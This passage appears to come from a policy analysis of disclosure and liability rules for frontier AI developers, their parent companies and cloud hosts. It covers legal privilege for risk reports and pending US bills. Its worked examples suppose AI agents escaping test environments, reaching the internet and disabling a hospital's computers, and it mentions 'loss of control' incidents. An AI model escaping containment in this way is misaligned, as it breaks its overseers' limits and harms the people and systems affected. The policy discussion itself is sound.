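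The United States has no comparable list. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal regulators examine work that a supplier does for a bank as if the bank were doing it itself. Banks must tell their regulator about such contracts. Under a later rule, a supplier must warn its bank customers as soon as possible about an incident likely to disrupt their services for four hours or more. The bank must then notify its regulator within 36 hours if the incident is serious enough.

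Contract terms can bind suppliers that no authority has designated. For its most important services, an EU bank must get the right to inspect and audit the supplier, notice of developments that could affect the service, and a workable way to leave. A small bank could hardly get such terms from Amazon on its own, but it has a better chance when every competitor must ask for them too.

An AI law could similarly require large frontier developers to include certain terms in their contracts with hosts, such as prompt notice of security incidents, access for the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028, and a warning before the host withdraws computing capacity. The state would need no new power over the hosts. But it would depend on the developer to complain if a host broke the terms, and a developer that cannot quickly replace its host may keep quiet.

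### Reporting on oneself and reporting on a customer

The financial rules mostly require a supplier to provide information about its own service, and requiring it to report on a customer is a much bigger step. The 2024 proposals did not always distinguish between the two. BIS's cluster reports would have described the operator's own machines, while SB 1047's records would have covered the customers who rented them.

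In the earlier example, cloud firm C hosts laboratory L. In a report on its own risks, C would explain how it protects the machines that hold L's model weights, what would happen if a data centre failed, and whether its contract limits when L can release a model. C would also report any intrusion into those machines, even if L had not noticed it. This would close a gap in California's law, which does not require developers to report thefts of model weights that injure nobody.

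In a report on its customer, C would give L's identity, the number of chips, the dates and the estimated amount of computing. L would still have to explain what the model can do and whether it is safe. C can hardly object that it lacks the information to report on its own security and contracts, since it knows them better than anyone else does. The report on its customer is more contentious.

### The objections to reporting on customers

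Customers may not want a supplier to reveal their plans, since a developer's rivals could learn a lot from the date and size of its latest training run. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also cites an objection that identity checks by cloud firms would conflict with privacy rules, and doubts that monitoring the content of customers' work on the required scale would be legally or commercially viable.

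These concerns are serious if hosts have to check thousands of small customers or look at what they are doing, but weaker for a confidential report on the few companies that rent enough chips to train a frontier model. Such a report should contain only totals, because detailed measurements from individual machines could reveal something about the customer's data.

Hosts also have conflicts of interest. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, which gives them a reason to withhold information from a regulator that might hurt it. They also compete with Anthropic, which gives them a reason to exaggerate its problems. Heim and colleagues expected only a limited effect on competition because the rules would apply to few hosts and very large customers. Such a narrow rule would save costs, but it wouldn't remove the conflict, because those few hosts include Anthropic's biggest investors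 and closest rivals.

A host would have less room to favour or harm its customer if it reported a fixed set of figures rather than a written opinion. The developer could receive a copy and correct mistakes, and the law could forbid the host from passing the figures to its own AI researchers. The regulator should decide whether to cut off a customer. Leaving that decision to hosts would be much riskier than having them report figures, because a host could stop a competitor's training and claim it was complying with the law.

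Critics can also argue that hosts know too little about models for their reports to improve safety. The incidents of 2026 give this argument some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic did not at first mention any warning from a cloud host. Hosts might look for unusual bursts of computing that suggest misuse, such as a search for software vulnerabilities, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* questions whether such bursts would stand out from normal use.

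A report on computing would have the more modest purpose of letting a regulator check whether the developer has left something out. Suppose a host reports that a developer used 2 × 10^26 operations in the spring. If the developer's summaries of internal use still mention no new model by the autumn, the regulator would know to ask why, which it wouldn't at present. The explanation may be innocent, such as a failed run or a group of smaller models.

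Finally, customers could move to foreign data centres or build their own. Chinese companies have done something similar. When the United States restricted chip sales to China, demand rose in neighbouring countries, where data centres could rent out the same chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). American developers would find it harder to leave. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to its hosts, and no developer is likely to move a frontier training cluster abroad to avoid a form that its host files twice a year. A developer might move if the law gave hosts the power to stop its work.

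Self-owned data centres are a bigger gap, because Google, Meta and xAI can already train on their own group's machines. The law could cover these data centres by placing the reporting duty on whoever operates a large cluster, whether or not the user is an outside customer. Heim and colleagues also argued that a company should not avoid the duty by describing its use as internal.

Developers that rent from several suppliers would be harder to monitor. Anthropic buys computing from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX for ordinary commercial reasons, and no single supplier can see its total use. A regulator that received all four reports could add them up, but the total would only be an upper limit on the computing used for training, because much of it serves Anthropic's paying customers.

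## Can a risk report be used in court, and should it be protected?

People who sue an AI developer can usually obtain its risk reports and use them as evidence. The reports California receives are exempt from public-records requests, but a court can still order the developer to hand over its own copy. Two California laws on AI audits, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, do not change this.

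Developers therefore have a reason to write as little as possible, and parent companies would too if they had to report. Lawmakers have dealt with the same problem in aviation, medicine, insurance and securities law by protecting some reports. Research suggests that protection can produce more reports, especially where individuals fear punishment. There is much less evidence that companies become more candid when they are shielded from their victims. Narrowly protecting analysis written for a regulator could still be worthwhile, as long as victims can get the test results, incident records and budget decisions behind it.

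### How a warning becomes evidence

In most negligence cases, an injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a danger it could have foreseen. A risk report can prove that the company did foresee it. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. A risk report may also contain the figures for that comparison.

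Suppose a developer's report estimates a 2 percent chance each year that an agent will escape a test and do $300 million of damage to outside systems. Better isolation would cost $2 million a year and reduce the chance to 0.5 percent, preventing an expected $4.5 million of harm a year. The developer's own report therefore shows that it should have paid for the isolation.

The developer cannot necessarily defend itself by showing that its rivals were equally careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which the court found a breach of the duty of care because a tugboat had no working radio receiver, although going without one was common practice. The paper argues that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force, because courts can use them to decide what is reasonable. A court could use the safety framework that a large developer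 publishes under SB 53 in the same way.

A written warning can also lead to punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford after a Pinto caught fire in a rear-end collision. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and there was evidence that spending about $15 a car would have made it much safer. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced amount in 1981. In California, a company generally pays punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or senior manager knew of it, approved it or took part. A risk report signed by a director could make that much easier to prove.

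Group-wide reports create a further legal risk for parent companies. A parent is not normally liable for its subsidiary's wrongs, but it can be liable for its own part in them. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), Zambian villagers sued Vedanta, a British mining company, over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The UK Supreme Court let the case proceed, partly because Vedanta had published material in which it arguably took responsibility for environmental standards across the group. A parent that explains in detail how it supervises its AI laboratory could give victims the same argument.

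Investors can use internal warnings too. In the lawsuit over the Google+ fault, shareholders relied on a memo in which Google's legal and policy staff warned that disclosure would probably attract regulators' attention. Investors suing for securities fraud must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and a memo like that helps them do so.

California's AB 316 also bars a developer sued over harm involving AI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, according to LexBlog's summary. Lawsuits are therefore more likely to depend on what the developer knew and what it did about it, which a good risk report records.

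Kierans and colleagues think that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear security, based partly on work with judges, attorneys and insurers, which found that good governance records can reduce a company's exposure and improve its access to insurance. This is convincing for a company that fixed the dangers it found, but one that released the model anyway would be better off in court without the record. Regulators most need to hear about that decision to release.

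### Why the usual shields are weak

*Attorney-client privilege* protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that it can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. An engineer who told a lawyer that a test environment was insecure would still have to answer if asked under oath whether it was. *Work-product protection* covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. The quarterly summary that SB 53 requires a developer to send to California would rarely qualify for either.

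Capital One claimed legal protection for a report on a 2019 breach in which a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, to respond to incidents. After the breach, the bank's lawyers signed a new agreement under which Mandiant did largely the same work but reported to them. Capital One then gave Mandiant's report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. In 2020 a federal court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit, and ordered it to give the report to the customers who were suing.

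In 2015, by contrast, a court let Target withhold much of the material from an investigation done for its lawyers. Target had run a separate investigation for its ordinary business needs. Other companies responded to rulings like the one against Capital One by writing less. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people involved in responding to cyberattacks. They reported in 2023 that lawyers often told investigators not to put findings or recommendations in writing, which made it harder for the company to learn from the attack.

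Some American courts have recognised a *self-critical analysis privilege* for candid internal reviews. In 1970 a federal court in Washington, D.C. applied this reasoning to protect a hospital's meetings about patient care, but few courts have extended the privilege far. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have many other reasons to carry them out. California's state courts cannot create such a privilege because the state's evidence code leaves new privileges to the legislature.

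Federal evidence rules also protect *later repairs*. A victim cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was careless before it, which encourages companies to make repairs without fear of admitting fault. But the rule does not cover a warning written before the accident, and many courts do not apply it to the investigation afterwards. If a developer isolated its test network in June after a break-in in May, the victim could probably still use both the April report recommending isolation and the June report explaining what went wrong.

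### Five kinds of protection

A proposal to "protect" risk reports could mean at least five things, which have very different consequences for victims.

| Protection | Example | What it does | What a victim can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from public-records requests | California's SB 53 | Stops the public from demanding the state's copy | Demand the developer's copy in a lawsuit |
| No waiver of privilege | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Lets a company share information with the government without losing a privilege it already had | Demand anything that was not privileged before |
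| Exclusion from evidence | Federal law on air-accident reports | Keeps an official investigation report out of a damages trial | Use the facts and hire experts to interpret them |
| Privilege for the filing | State insurance laws; Patient Safety Act of 2005 | Keeps the report from private litigants | Look for the same facts in other records |
| Immunity or safe harbour | Securities reform law of 1995; Y2K disclosure act of 1998 | Limits liability for certain statements | Sue only if the company failed to meet the conditions |

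The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) provides only the weakest of these protections. It exempts three kinds of document from public disclosure: incident reports, internal-use assessments and reports from employees who work on catastrophic risk. Lawmakers explained that publishing them could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident, but did not mention lawsuits. They also wrote that the act does "not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Developers must keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, and a victim can ask for them.

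The federal cybersecurity act goes a little further, letting a company keep any existing privilege over information about cyber threats or defences that it gives the government under the act. This might cover an AI developer's description of how an agent broke into a system. It probably would not cover an account of why managers had refused to pay for better isolation, because that is not information about a cyber threat.

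This protection is also unreliable, because the act keeps reaching its expiry date. It was due to end on 30 September 2025, and Congress later extended it to 11 December 2026 (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). The act has already lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The House wants to extend it through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, but Senator Rand Paul insists on adding a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A developer therefore cannot assume that the act will be in force when it shares sensitive information.

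In the United States, federal law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's air-crash reports in lawsuits for damages. Under the board's rules, this ban covers its conclusions about probable cause, but courts can use its investigators' factual reports. A family suing an airline can therefore use the maintenance records and flight data but has to find its own expert to explain the cause. The law does not give the same protection to an airline's own safety reports.

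Insurance law gives stronger protection by keeping Form F and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment filings from private litigants. But the model laws cover documents in the regulator's possession or control, so it is less clear whether they also protect the insurer's own copy.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 avoids that uncertainty. It protects analysis that a hospital prepares for an approved patient safety organisation, which studies errors from many hospitals. The protection also covers the hospital's own copy, but patients who sue can still obtain medical records and other original documents.

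Hospitals and patients have fought over whether the federal act protects reports that state law also requires. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not use the act to withhold incident reports that state rules required. An AI law that made a group-wide report privileged would raise the same question, because SB 53 already requires incident reports and companies could be tempted to treat the same information as privileged.

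Safe harbours protect a company even when the victim has the document. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors cannot win a private lawsuit over a listed company's forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. They also lose if they cannot prove the company knew the forecast was false. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still take action.

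The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 1998 encouraged companies to share information about computers that might fail when the year changed from 1999 to 2000. Anyone who sued over a misleading statement generally had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the company had made it knowingly or recklessly. Claimants also could not use a specially labelled disclosure to prove that its contents were true. The Act protected statements made over about three years, but it did not excuse a company for selling a computer that failed.

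A state privilege may have little effect in some of the most expensive lawsuits. Federal courts apply federal privilege law to federal claims, so a judge hearing a securities fraud case could order a developer to produce a report that is privileged under state law.

### What California decided in 2026

California considered giving AI developers immunity and then dropped the idea. SB 813 was introduced in February 2025 on an unrelated subject, and its author later replaced the text with a plan for private bodies to certify AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) described the new version as giving "civil immunity" for harm caused by a certified model. Lawmakers then replaced the immunity with a weaker protection, a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove.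 They removed the presumption in January 2026.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) had proposed a similar bargain. Private bodies overseen by government would certify developers that chose to join and met a higher standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, but not from claims under civil rights or consumer protection law. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

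Ball's plan gives developers a stronger reason to accept inspection than a privilege for their reports would. Its weakness is that certifiers would compete for customers and could do so by being lenient. He proposed safeguards against this, but if they failed, a victim would bear much of the loss.

The final version of SB 813 does not grant immunity. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", and no company has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit's compliance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can cite the audit as evidence of care, but the plaintiff can respond that it was superficial or that the developer ignored its findings. Failing to meet one of the law's standards does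 not by itself create liability.

AB 1405, a related law signed on the same day, may give victims more evidence. From 1 January 2029, anyone auditing whether a company's controls for an AI system meet the requirements of state law must register with the state. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor's report must describe, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. It must also cover whether the company followed its own safety standards, within the scope of the audit, and what the auditor could not examine. Auditors must keep the reports and supporting documents for at least 10 years.

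A victim's lawyer could use an audit that lists a weakness and a reasonable fix to show both that the company knew of the danger and that it could have prevented the harm. AB 1405 does not make the audit report confidential or privileged. Earlier drafts barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances, but lawmakers dropped that clause. Companies and auditors can still agree on confidentiality by contract, though a contract does not override a court order.

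Some developers may respond by avoiding voluntary audits, since neither California law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. Large developers won't be able to avoid creating an audit record this way in Illinois, which will require them to have an audit every year from 2028.

### Does protection lead to more candid reports?

The best evidence on whether legal protection encourages disclosure comes from the 1995 safe harbour in securities law. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) studied 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies before and after the reform. In the first year after it, more of these companies published sales and earnings forecasts, and the number of forecasts also rose. The increase was larger among companies that faced a higher risk of lawsuits, which supports the idea that fear of liability had held them back. But the study had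 no comparison group of similar companies that the law didn't cover, and the technology industry was changing quickly at the time.

Being sued over their disclosures seems to make companies disclose less. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) examined companies involved in 827 such lawsuits between 1996 and 2005 and found that they gave investors less information afterwards. This happened even though the safe harbour was already in force, so a safe harbour evidently does not remove the fear of litigation.

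Forecasts are also quite different from admissions of danger. A study of risk factors by Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard (2016) is closer to the question for AI. Before 2005, most companies could choose whether to describe their risks in annual reports, and doing so helped them qualify for the safe harbour. Companies more likely to be sued listed more risks, updated them more and described them more readably. When the SEC made risk factors compulsory, the other companies improved their disclosures and the gap narrowed. This suggests that the threat of lawsuits can improve disclosure when the law rewards specific warnings. Removing the threat altogether might have made disclosure worse.

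In 2001, Denmark changed its law to require air traffic controllers to report certain errors and to promise them confidentiality and freedom from punishment if they did. The Danish air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Part of the increase probably came from the new duty to report and the publicity around it. The figures also don't measure how useful the reports were.

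American pilots have a similar arrangement through a reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator usually imposes no penalty, though it can still record a violation. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. Pilots and other aviation staff file tens of thousands of reports a year, which suggests they value the protection.

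Evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. Susan Scheutzow (1999) compared American states with stronger and weaker protection for hospitals' reviews of their doctors. She measured how seriously hospitals conducted these reviews by the number of disciplinary actions they reported to a national database. Stronger protection was not associated with more reports, and penalties for failing to report seemed to matter more. States differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that protection has no effect.

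Legal protection also does little if staff do not recognise an event as worth reporting. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital reporting systems captured only about 14 percent of the harm that Medicare patients suffered in hospital. Staff often did not think the events were reportable. Developers were similarly slow to notice several of the AI incidents of 2026.

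Lawsuits against the University of Michigan's hospital system fell after it began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that the rate dropped from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts. The study compared only one system before and after the change, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in the state. Its patients wanted an explanation and could accept a settlement, whereas an AI incident with thousands of victims might be much harder to settle.

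Aviation's success may not carry over to AI companies' annual reports, because the Danish controllers and American pilots were individuals who feared losing their jobs or licences. A company decides what to report after taking legal advice, and it has a financial interest in the result. An AI law could copy the aviation approach for staff by banning punishment of engineers who report their mistakes, without shielding the company from claims by people it harmed.

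### What victims and regulators could lose

Someone harmed by an AI system will often have little evidence apart from the developer's records. A hospital whose computers stop working may see only unfamiliar network traffic, and cannot tell which model was responsible, what the model had done in earlier tests or whether the developer's staff had warned about it. If the one document that brings these facts together is privileged, the hospital may not know which other records to ask for.

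If victims have less evidence, developers also have less reason to be careful. Suppose an accident would cause $200 million of harm and has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. The developer could prevent it with a safeguard that costs $4 million a year. If victims could prove fault in 60 percent of cases, the developer's expected damages would be $6 million a year, and it would save money by buying the safeguard. If a privilege reduced their chance of proving fault to 30 percent, expected damages would fall to $3 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. Companies also worry about their reputation and their customers, but the incentive would be weaker.

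Lawsuits sometimes uncover dangers that regulators miss. After Brooke Melton died in a car crash in Georgia in 2010, her family's lawyer and an expert discovered that General Motors had changed a faulty ignition switch without changing the part number. The road safety regulator had already decided twice not to open a formal investigation of the cars. GM began a recall in 2014 that grew to about 2.6 million vehicles, and its compensation fund linked 124 deaths to the switch. A report to the regulator would have helped only if GM had reported honestly and the regulator had acted.

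Companies might also put bad news into a protected report to keep it from litigants. Under a broad AI privilege, a laboratory could label every worrying test result a draft for the annual report. In a comparable case, a federal judge found in 2006 that American cigarette makers had involved their lawyers in research on smoking and misused legal privilege to conceal documents. Companies can also avoid recording a danger at all. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found such "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. Privilege might reduce that kind of silence, since staff could discuss the danger without creating evidence, but the discussion would be unavailable to anyone hurt later.

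Developers argue more convincingly that a report could help criminals or rivals. But a judge can already order that only lawyers and experts see a sensitive document, and can close part of a hearing. These orders are imperfect, since each extra copy creates some risk of a leak, but they deal with the security problem without depriving the victim of evidence.

### Testing the usual compromise

The common compromise is to protect the report but leave the underlying facts available. How well this works depends on where else those facts can be found. In the earlier example, parent P owned most of laboratory L, and cloud firm C hosted L's training. Suppose L sends a regulator a privileged annual report in March. In May, one of L's agents escapes a test and disables a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues L and P for 40 million dollars.

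| What L's report contains | Where else it exists | Can the hospital get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet from the test environment four times last year | Test logs | Yes |
| L asked P for 3 million dollars to isolate the environment, and P refused | Emails and budget papers | Yes |
| L's staff estimated a one in five chance of a 40 million dollar accident within a year | Nowhere else | No |
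| L carried on because it wanted to meet a release date | Some executives' memories | Perhaps, by questioning them under oath |

The hospital can probably prove that L and P knew of the danger and that a fix was available. It would also have liked to show the jury the estimate, because one fifth of 40 million is 8 million, well above the 3 million cost of the fix. Without the estimate, the hospital must hire an expert to work out the probability from the four earlier escapes, and L's expert will dispute the answer. A large hospital can afford this, but a patient whose operation was cancelled probably can't.

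Suppose that L's staff had learned to be careful and had requested the 3 million dollars in a draft of the report instead of by email, and that P had refused in a comment on the draft. The hospital would still get the logs, but it would have no document showing that P refused the money. P might escape liability even though it made the same decision.

A law could prevent this by requiring companies to keep certain records outside the report, including records of test results, incidents, requests for safety funding and the responses to those requests. It could also specify that information a company would have recorded anyway does not become privileged by being included in the report. The Patient Safety Act has a similar exception for original records. The two sides would still argue about what a company would have recorded anyway, but a list of required records would prevent many of these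 disputes.

The privilege also causes a problem if L's chief executive testifies that nobody foresaw the accident, because the report shows that this is false but the hospital cannot use it. A judge could read the report in private and lift the protection when a company takes a position that the report contradicts. A nervous company might write less if the privilege were less certain, but that seems less harmful than letting a company mislead a jury while the regulator has the proof. The regulator should also be free to use the report in its own enforcement. Otherwise, L could avoid penalties by admitting violations in the report.

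### How sharing can destroy the protection

A group-wide report needs information from several companies, and passing privileged documents between them can put the documents' legal protection at risk. A company usually loses attorney-client privilege over a document if it voluntarily shows it to an outsider. Work-product protection, by contrast, normally survives unless the document reaches an opponent or someone likely to pass it to one.

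Courts generally let a parent and a wholly owned subsidiary share legal advice, especially if the same lawyers act for both. But the parent can lose the right to withhold that advice from the subsidiary if the two end up in a dispute. The Canadian telecoms company BCE stopped funding its subsidiary Teleglobe in 2002, and some of Teleglobe's own subsidiaries went bankrupt and sued BCE. In 2007 a US federal appeals court said that if BCE's lawyers had acted jointly for BCE and those subsidiaries, BCE could not withhold the shared advice from them. If P stopped funding L after a safety dispute, L's creditors might use P's legal advice about that dispute against P. If P sold L, the buyer would normally gain control of L's legal privilege.

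C is in a weaker position because it is outside the group. Companies with a common legal interest can sometimes exchange privileged documents without losing the privilege, but a shared commercial interest is usually not enough. In *Ambac v. Countrywide* (2016), New York's highest court held that this exception applies only if the companies face or reasonably expect a lawsuit together. Bank of America and Countrywide could not rely on it for communications about their merger, although they had agreed to keep them confidential. If L sent C its lawyers' analysis of a weakness in the test environment so that C could improve its servers, the hospital would have a good argument that L had given up the privilege.

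Board observers create the same problem, because they do not have a director's legal duties to the company. If L's lawyers advised the board about a dangerous model while an observer from C was in the room, L might lose the privilege. L could ask the observer to leave for that item, but C would then know less about a risk that its machines might help to contain.

Sharing a privileged document with a regulator can also waive the privilege. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question, including the one covering California, have held that a company can't show privileged material to the government and still withhold it from others. Congress made an exception for banks, which can give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing protection against other parties. SB 53 contains no such exception. A court is less likely to find a waiver when the law requires a company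 to hand over a document, but developers that volunteer more than SB 53 requires cannot count on that.

L can reduce the risk by separating facts from legal advice. It could send P and C the test logs, a description of the weakness and a list of repairs, and keep its lawyers' view of its liability in a different document. Everyone who needed to fix the environment would then have the information to do so. In a lawsuit, the hospital could probably obtain the documents L sent to P and C, so L would have to accept that telling its partners about a danger also creates evidence that it knew.

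## What could Congress and the courts change?

Congress could replace the state AI laws with national rules. The courts could stop Congress and state legislatures from making companies publish opinions about catastrophic risk. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the five main measures before it. The most developed of them, the FRONTIER Act, would make a developer's affiliates obey emergency orders but would not require them to report anything.

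### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925 in the House on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan had released a 269-page discussion draft in June. Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for only three years. The July bill has no such time limit.

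The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps California's threshold of 10^26 operations but measures a developer's size differently. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue over the past 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. In the earlier example, the independent laboratory L stayed out of the states' upper tier with revenue of $450 million. Under the bill, it would become "large" after paying for about two and a half training runs at $417 million each. A laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue would still not qualify as "large". The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

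The federal bill's definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary", while California's definition also covers direct control. Read literally, the federal definition excludes a parent that owns its laboratory directly, so parent P's revenue and spending would not count towards L's size. Like the state laws, the bill does not define "control".

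Most of the bill's reporting duties resemble those in state laws, including a published framework, quarterly confidential summaries on internal use, a yearly compliance audit and the same 5 and 50 percent ownership lists. The incident rule is broader than California's. A developer would have 72 hours to report any theft of model weights or loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face would arguably have qualified as a loss of control, though the bill doesn't define the phrase. The developer would also have to send a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security an unredacted copy of anything it published with redactions. Another clause conflicts with this requirement by giving officials only the redacted version of the yearly audit.

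A very large developer would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge, at least every six months, whether its safeguards are adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, which gives the developer less chance to soften it. If the verifier decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report that within seven days.

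These assessments would cover the company's governance and monitoring as a whole, including internal use, so they would be closer to a company-wide risk report than anything the states require. But the verifier has a right of access only to the developer's records and staff. If P refused L's request for safety money and L kept no record of it, the verifier would have no right to see P's budget papers.

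The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The order would bind every affiliate of the developer, as well as anyone who knew of the order and helped the developer violate it. Cloud firm C could face a penalty of $10 million a day for continuing to run L's suspended training. The order would normally extend to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's output, so a sister company could not distil a replacement. P and C could therefore have to act at once on a danger that they had no duty to report.

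Incident reports and internal-use summaries would be confidential, but the bill explicitly exempts only the verification material from the federal Freedom of Information Act. To withhold the reports and summaries, officials would have to rely on that act's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports, and the bill does not exempt their copies from state records laws.

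Developers would get no immunity or evidentiary privilege. Verifiers would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm caused by a model they had assessed, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the verifier, even if the verifier had knowingly passed a dangerous model.

The broad override of state law would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the override targets.

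States might keep some room to regulate the rest of the group. The override protects "artificial intelligence developers", a term that includes anyone who builds or owns a model. A passive investor, or a parent that owns only shares in a laboratory, may fall outside it. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build their own models, so they would have a good argument that the override protects them even when a state wants reports from them as hosts.

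### The other four measures

Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, Rijo (2026) found that the 37-page text circulating online never mentions Anthropic, and he treated its authorship as unverified. The text was last edited on 29 September and is unfinished, with an empty findings section and penalty amounts still in brackets or blank.

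This draft sets its compute threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the one used by the states and the FRONTIER Act, and has a revenue test of $500 million. Outside evaluators would review developers every 180 days and report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could not suspend a model itself and would have to ask a federal court in Washington, which could halt the model for an initial 45 days. Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from a hasty or political order, but it could delay action in an emergency.

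The Senate disclosure measure comes from two Democrats, Chris Coons and Brian Schatz, and two Republicans, Katie Britt and James Lankford. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce it against certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 24 September 2026). A House bill from March, H.R. 8094, also relies on the FTC. It would require disclosure of the computing used to train and run a model but creates no new penalties, according to Alston & Bird.

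Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill in September but had not yet published its text. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block releases, according to Stan, though companies could challenge a block in court. How much a duty of care would matter to victims could depend on whether they could sue for a breach of it or only the government could.

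The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November, would require a review of each new model before release. MeriTalk reports that developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model, its safety tests and the plans for deploying it. The review would take 30 days and could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The reported terms do not include regular disclosure about the company itself.

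In the table, a dash means that the accounts named above do not settle the point.

| Measure | Who is covered | Affiliates and partners | Reports and reviews | Confidentiality and liability | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 operations, with two higher tiers | Affiliates count towards size; emergency orders bind them and knowing helpers; neither reports | Quarterly summaries, yearly audit, six-monthly assessment of the largest | Summaries and incident reports confidential, redacted audits public; immunity for verifiers only | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, audits and incidents |
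| Anthropic-linked draft | Developers above 10^25 operations, with a $500 million revenue test | Reported duties fall on developers and evaluators | Outside review every 180 days | Public safety plans and model reports; liability: – | Overrides much the same rules |
| Senate disclosure measure | Certain AI companies | – | – | – | – |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Reported duties fall on developers | – | – | Overrides state AI laws |
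| American AI Security Act | Developers of covered foundation models | Reported duties fall on developers | Review before release, none at fixed intervals | NSA sees the model and test information; liability: – | – |

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce H.R. 9925 and the American AI Security Act. The Senate's duty-of-care talks will also change, since Thune will no longer control the chamber's timetable and Cruz will no longer chair its Commerce Committee.

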